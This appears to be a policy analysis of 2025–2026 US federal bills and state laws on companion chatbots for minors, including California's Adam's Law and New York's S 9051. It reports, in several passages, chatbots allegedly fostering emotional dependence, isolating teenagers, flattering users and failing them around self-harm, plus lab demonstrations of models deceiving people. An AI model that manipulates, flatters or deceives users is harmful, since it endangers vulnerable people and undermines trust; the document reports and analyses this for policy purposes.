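The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's verifiable consent for every minor who opens an account. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), companies would also have to give parents tools to monitor chatbot use and could not use minors' data for targeted advertising. The bill would also require a National Science Foundation study of chatbots' effects on children's mental health and relationships. Such research was scarce at the 2025 hearing.

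Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so his parents might well have consented. Monitoring tools would probably have mattered more, because both families discovered the conversations only after their sons died.

The SAFE KIDS Act, which Curtis and Schiff introduced on June 23, would put heavier duties on companies. They would have to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children and commission yearly independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill would bar them from letting chatbots mimic human emotions in ways that isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence. If a child appeared to be in imminent danger, including from suicidal thoughts, the company would have to offer crisis resources and promptly notify the parents. SB 243 requires neither audits nor alerts to parents. The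 Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee.

In late July, Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced another bill, this one to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House took a broader approach. On June 29, it overwhelmingly passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package combines a revised KOSA with other internet bills, and one provision would forbid chatbots to present themselves as licensed professionals. It deals much less with companion chatbots than the GUARD Act does.

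Key senators opposed the package before it reached them, saying it did too little to hold technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced four proposals of its own, including KOSA and the CHATBOT Act. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

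The House and Senate disagree mainly about liability. The senators want a legal duty on companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, which the House left out (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. This dispute is older than the chatbot cases and mainly concerns social media companies. The Senate passed KOSA 91–3 in July 2024, before either family had sued, but the House never voted on it. Lawmakers later attached chatbot rules to KOSA, which was popular but had already stalled once.

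### Objections to age checks and parental controls

An operator cannot identify which users are minors without also checking the adults. Civil-liberties groups object that adults would have to reveal who they are to use a lawful service, and that a company could hold proof of identity alongside very private conversations. KOSA's supporters point out that the bill's text does not require age verification. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied in June, in an article in Techdirt's *Kosa stories*, that the House package has different age rules for different services, and that many companies would check everyone's age to avoid the legal risk.

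The foundation objects to compulsory parental controls too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, called the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The bill's consent rule would be hard on teenagers who want information about something they cannot discuss at home, or whose parents never get around to approving an account.

Critics propose different alternatives. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas from social media regulation. Ambrose instead favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

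Cruz and Schatz argue that their bill gives families power they now lack. It would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Cruz also said that fast-developing chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", which matches what Garcia and the Raines have described. To protect privacy, the GUARD Act would let operators collect only the data they need to verify age and would bar them from keeping it longer than necessary, selling it or sharing it. These limits would reduce the privacy risk but would not help adults who want to remain anonymous.

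A court would probably have to settle the constitutional question. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That decision helps the sponsors, but it concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Most of what a companion chatbot writes is not in that category, so a ban on all companionship for minors would be harder to defend. The GUARD Act's findings call the protection of children from these products "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when they apply their strictest test to limits on speech.

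### Preemption

Congress has been more divided over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, than over the chatbot bills themselves. AI companies and the Trump administration want one national standard in place of many state laws. In the spring of 2025, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for children's safety, then abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, such as KOSA. The Senate removed the ban by 99–1 on July 1, so children's safety was already an obstacle to preemption two months before the Raines sued.

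President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court and called for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. A White House framework from March 2026 endorsed parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content for minors, according to PYMNTS. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were nevertheless increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

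By June 2026, the administration was offering KOSA, federal age verification and a law against unauthorized digital replicas of people in exchange for Congress blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The offer might have attracted senators who had wanted KOSA for years, but it also tied rules that nearly everyone supported to preemption, the most disputed question in AI policy.

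Other drafts would preempt different kinds of law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft covers laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most companion chatbot laws regulate how companies offer a finished product, so they might survive. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The GUARD Act would instead leave in force any state law that protects users at least as well as it does.

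An exception for child safety may protect less than it seems to, because some rules, such as SB 243's on crisis referrals, cover users of every age. If Congress spared only laws about children, a company could argue that its duties toward adults no longer applied. That would matter to many of the plaintiffs now suing OpenAI, because their relatives were adults when they died.

### The end of the session

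In November 2026, supporters of online safety laws were looking to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, often with unrelated measures attached. The Senate's draft includes a proposal by Hawley and Durbin to let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The proposal is not specific to chatbots. On November 16, the two senators also introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration clauses when a minor has been harmed online. The bill's main example was the gaming platform Roblox, but it would address the complaint that Jane Doe had brought to the same subcommittee 14 months earlier.

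Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Hawley and Cruz will lose their chairmanships, and Durbin is retiring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but that the new majority's plans for AI are still unclear. If the GUARD Act lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again, though most of them are Democrats.

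## The state laws of 2026 and other explanations for them

Many states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, but Congress did not. California enacted its second in September and named it after Adam Raine. New York followed in October with strict limits on what chatbots may say to minors. Lawmakers in both states cited deaths as a reason. Groups that had fought social media companies for years also backed them, and OpenAI helped shape the California law.

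### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Californians can pass laws directly by ballot measure. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, prepared a measure on children's use of AI, and OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, prepared a rival. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required age assurance, parental controls and independent audits, and kept chatbots from simulating romance with minors.

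Other child-safety and technology policy groups criticized the measure and how its sponsors had written it. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill by Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks built on the measure's framework.

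Five business groups took a position of "oppose unless amended" in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter dated April 14. They welcomed the bill's general approach of letting minors use chatbots with safeguards. But they said nobody could apply a standard of psychological harm to "a reasonable child" when the bill covered everyone from toddlers to 17-year-olds. They also objected to the audits and to punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. The letter suggested defining privacy and discrimination harms by existing law, and the version of the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), prepared for a hearing a week later, did so.

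The bill's authors made larger changes after June. The June text required yearly audits, while the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires one every two years, starting by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including Character Technologies, are exempt until 2032. The authors dropped punitive damages and a plan to let researchers study audit data, but they added prohibitions that some children's groups had wanted, including one on chatbots expressing romantic interest in a child.

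OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, negotiated with the bill's three authors in talks that sometimes grew heated, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part too. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, won an exemption from most of the law for operators that exclude minors. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman tried to lobby Newsom before the vote, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly.

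OpenAI endorsed the bill on August 31, and it passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 that night. Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10 along with 12 other bills on children and technology. Wiener (2026) reported in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* that Maria Raine attended the signing with a photograph of her son.

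### What the law changes for a 15-year-old

Under SB 243, a 15-year-old gets most of the protections for minors only if the operator knows her age. Adam's Law repeals that rule and requires operators either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that her phone's operating system will send the app her age range, 13 to 15. If she uses a web browser, the operator will have to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Under the state's proposed rules for that law, a typed birthday will not be enough.

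From July 1, 2027, she will be able to chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot will not send her notifications or use earlier conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings, and a parent can also block her access until she turns 16. Once she is 16, the operator may let the chatbot remember past conversations if it has controls that keep the safeguards from weakening. The time limit would have affected Adam Raine, who by his parents' account was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, but the stricter memory rule would not have applied to him because he was 16.

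The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering the user excessively, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support or telling her to hide that she uses it. Together with the rule on romantic interest, these provisions cover much of the conduct that Megan Garcia alleged and that SB 243 does not address.

If the operator finds a "credible and imminent threat" that she will harm herself, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to hers or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the alert to parents as mandatory, but the text lets the operator choose. That choice matters because both sides say ChatGPT had repeatedly told Adam to seek help. The June version would have required the operator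 to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm.

If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Garcia had told senators that Character Technologies withheld some of her son's last messages.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and reduce them. If a violation of the main safeguards harms a child, the child or their parents can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

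The repeal of SB 243's rules for known minors takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacements do. During those months, California's chatbot laws would apparently not require the three-hour reminders or the measures against sexual content, although the suicide protocol would remain.

### The spread to other states

Five states enacted chatbot laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Early in 2026, legislators in 34 states were considering 98 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Democrats had introduced 53% of them and Republicans 46%. By November, the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) put the total at nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and most of these have not become law.

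The number of enacted laws depends on the definition of a chatbot law. In June 2026, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states, leaving out Utah, Maine and New Hampshire, whose 2025 laws apparently did not fit the model it described. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) includes any law that explicitly defines or targets chatbots, and by late summer it listed 16 laws in 15 states. Republicans were the lead sponsors in Georgia and Nebraska, and Democrats in Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Washington.

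The laws in Eichen and Leong's count share a basic structure. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI and respond when someone mentions self-harm. Minors get more frequent reminders, limits on sexual content and some protection from manipulation. The laws differ mainly in scope. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship.

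New York's law, S 9051, goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) still lets minors use companion chatbots, but it lists 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not offer them. A chatbot may not tell minors that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, flatter them, offer personal opinions, or ask about their feelings unprompted. A companion without these features would be little more than a search assistant, so the law comes close to banning AI companionship for minors.

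The New York attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law gives families no right to sue.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to tell ordinary conversation from a violation. Two of them could make chatbots less safe. A chatbot is barred from using what a minor said about her mental health more than 12 hours earlier, so it might have to ignore signs that she has been getting worse for weeks. The ban on unprompted questions about emotions might keep it from asking a withdrawn teenager how she is. OpenAI argues that memory helps its systems recognize such patterns, although the Raines blame the same feature for deepening their son's dependence.

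### Deaths as focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills affect policy. The theory predicts that officials pay more attention soon after the public learns of the harm, and that groups already seeking change use the event to recruit support. John Kingdon, whose work Birkland built on, argued that policymakers usually choose solutions that someone has already drafted. Attention to the problem later fades, so many events lead to hearings but no law.

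The chatbot deaths fit part of this description. The public learned of Sewell Setzer's death eight months after it happened and of Adam Raine's after more than four, in both cases because the parents sued. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, before either boy, but her family did not sue until September 2025, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated and isolated her. Her death could not have moved legislators while nobody outside her family connected it to a chatbot. The lawsuits were the focusing events, and families and lawyers chose when to file them.

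Politicians said that the deaths mattered. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Hochul on "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". California's committee staff listed deaths and attacks in which families or investigators suspected that a chatbot had played a part. But politicians have good reason to cite a tragedy in support of a bill they already want, and Hochul was running for reelection.

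The bills' contents are better evidence of what moved lawmakers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many of the 2026 proposals addressed the same problems as the lawsuits, especially emotional dependence and missing age checks or parental controls. But Adam's Law also covers advertising and the sale of children's data, which the families did not blame for their sons' deaths.

Newsom's two decisions are harder to attribute to the deaths. He already knew about the deaths when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, and 11 months later he signed Adam's Law, which covers much of the same behavior. Adam's Law met his objection to AB 1064 by requiring "reasonable measures" to prevent the harms instead of barring minors from any chatbot that could foreseeably cause them. OpenAI's support may also have made it easier to sign.

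### The social media campaign, the companies and the tests

Many of the people behind these laws had already spent years working on the dangers of social media. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, quotes Padilla as saying of those dangers, "We have seen the consequences of our inaction." Common Sense Media also drew the comparison with social media when it announced the ballot measure. It helped write New York's bill with the state's attorney general, according to the Office of State Senator Kristen Gonzalez. More than 20 organizations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed that bill, Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported.

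This campaign gave legislators rules and ideas to reuse, as well as arguments. California and New York both rely on age-assurance rules from their social media laws, and New York's bill borrowed ideas from AB 1064. The campaign therefore explains how states could write detailed laws so quickly, but not why they turned to chatbots in 2025, since its groups had been active long before then. The lawsuits and the leak of Meta's rules that August explain the timing better.

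Companies had their own reasons to support legislation. In 2025, OpenAI favored a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A year later it asked Newsom to sign a California AI bill, which suggests that it expected regulation and wanted a say in it. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praised the bill for preserving "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature" and for recognizing that AI is not social media. If legislators treated AI as social media, OpenAI could face tighter restrictions on features meant to keep users coming back.

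The companies did not get everything they wanted. Families can still sue, and TechNet complained that the audits had returned after industry had persuaded legislators to remove them from SB 243. The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition, argued that risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. That would have given OpenAI an advantage, but the revenue exemption removes much of it until 2032. The companies' influence explains the softer terms better than it explains why California passed a law at all.

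Tests by watchdog groups also put pressure on legislators. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. They also repeatedly sent the underlying model 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The next month, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversation with 50 Character.AI characters through children's accounts. Their adult testers logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The testers chose the prompts and steered the conversations, so these rates do not describe a typical teenager's experience. Both reports came out within a month of the Raine suit, so their separate effect on legislators cannot be measured from timing alone.

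Academic research also influenced the debate. California's Assembly committee staff cited a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a conflict. The study supports the rule on flattery more strongly than any of the deaths do, because the researchers compared people who had received flattering answers with people who had not.

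### Frontier-AI laws without a death

California and New York also regulated developers of the most advanced, or frontier, AI models in 2025, though lawmakers had no comparable death to cite. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened. The experts cited developers' own safety evaluations, lab demonstrations of models deceiving people, and the history of industries, such as tobacco, that hid risks from the public.

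Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19. It requires developers to write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Its sponsors relied on expert warnings and on voluntary safety commitments developers had already made.

Two states had frontier-AI laws at the end of 2025, so legislators don't need a death to regulate AI. But five states had chatbot laws by then, and at least ten more adopted them within months. The deaths may have helped chatbot laws spread more widely, since a legislator in Idaho or Nebraska can more easily justify a law by pointing to a child's death than to a hypothetical catastrophe.

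The comparison is imperfect because frontier-AI laws mostly require a few large developers to disclose plans and report incidents, while Adam's Law and S 9051 regulate what a product used by millions of teenagers may say. The politics also overlap. Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act and New York's chatbot bill, and public alarm over the deaths may have made voters more willing to support any AI law.

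### Whether tragedies make poor laws

Critics worry that legislators who write a law after a terrible case will apply that case's lessons to everyone. That worry supports Ambrose's call for safeguards against documented harms rather than blanket bans. TechNet objected that Adam's Law would set the same time limits for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork as for one confiding in a companion. It also noted that California had no evidence yet on whether SB 243 was working, because operators' first reports to the state are not due until July 2027.

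Padilla answered that waiting had already failed children once, with social media. That is a good argument for acting on suicide and sexual role-play, where a mistake can be irreversible and few people would defend what the rules forbid. It is a weaker argument for the two-hour limit, because nobody has shown that two hours is safer than three, or that the limit would help most of the teenagers it affects. A parent can lift the limit by linking an account. If no parent does, the limit stays, and the operator has no linked parent to alert if the teenager is in danger.
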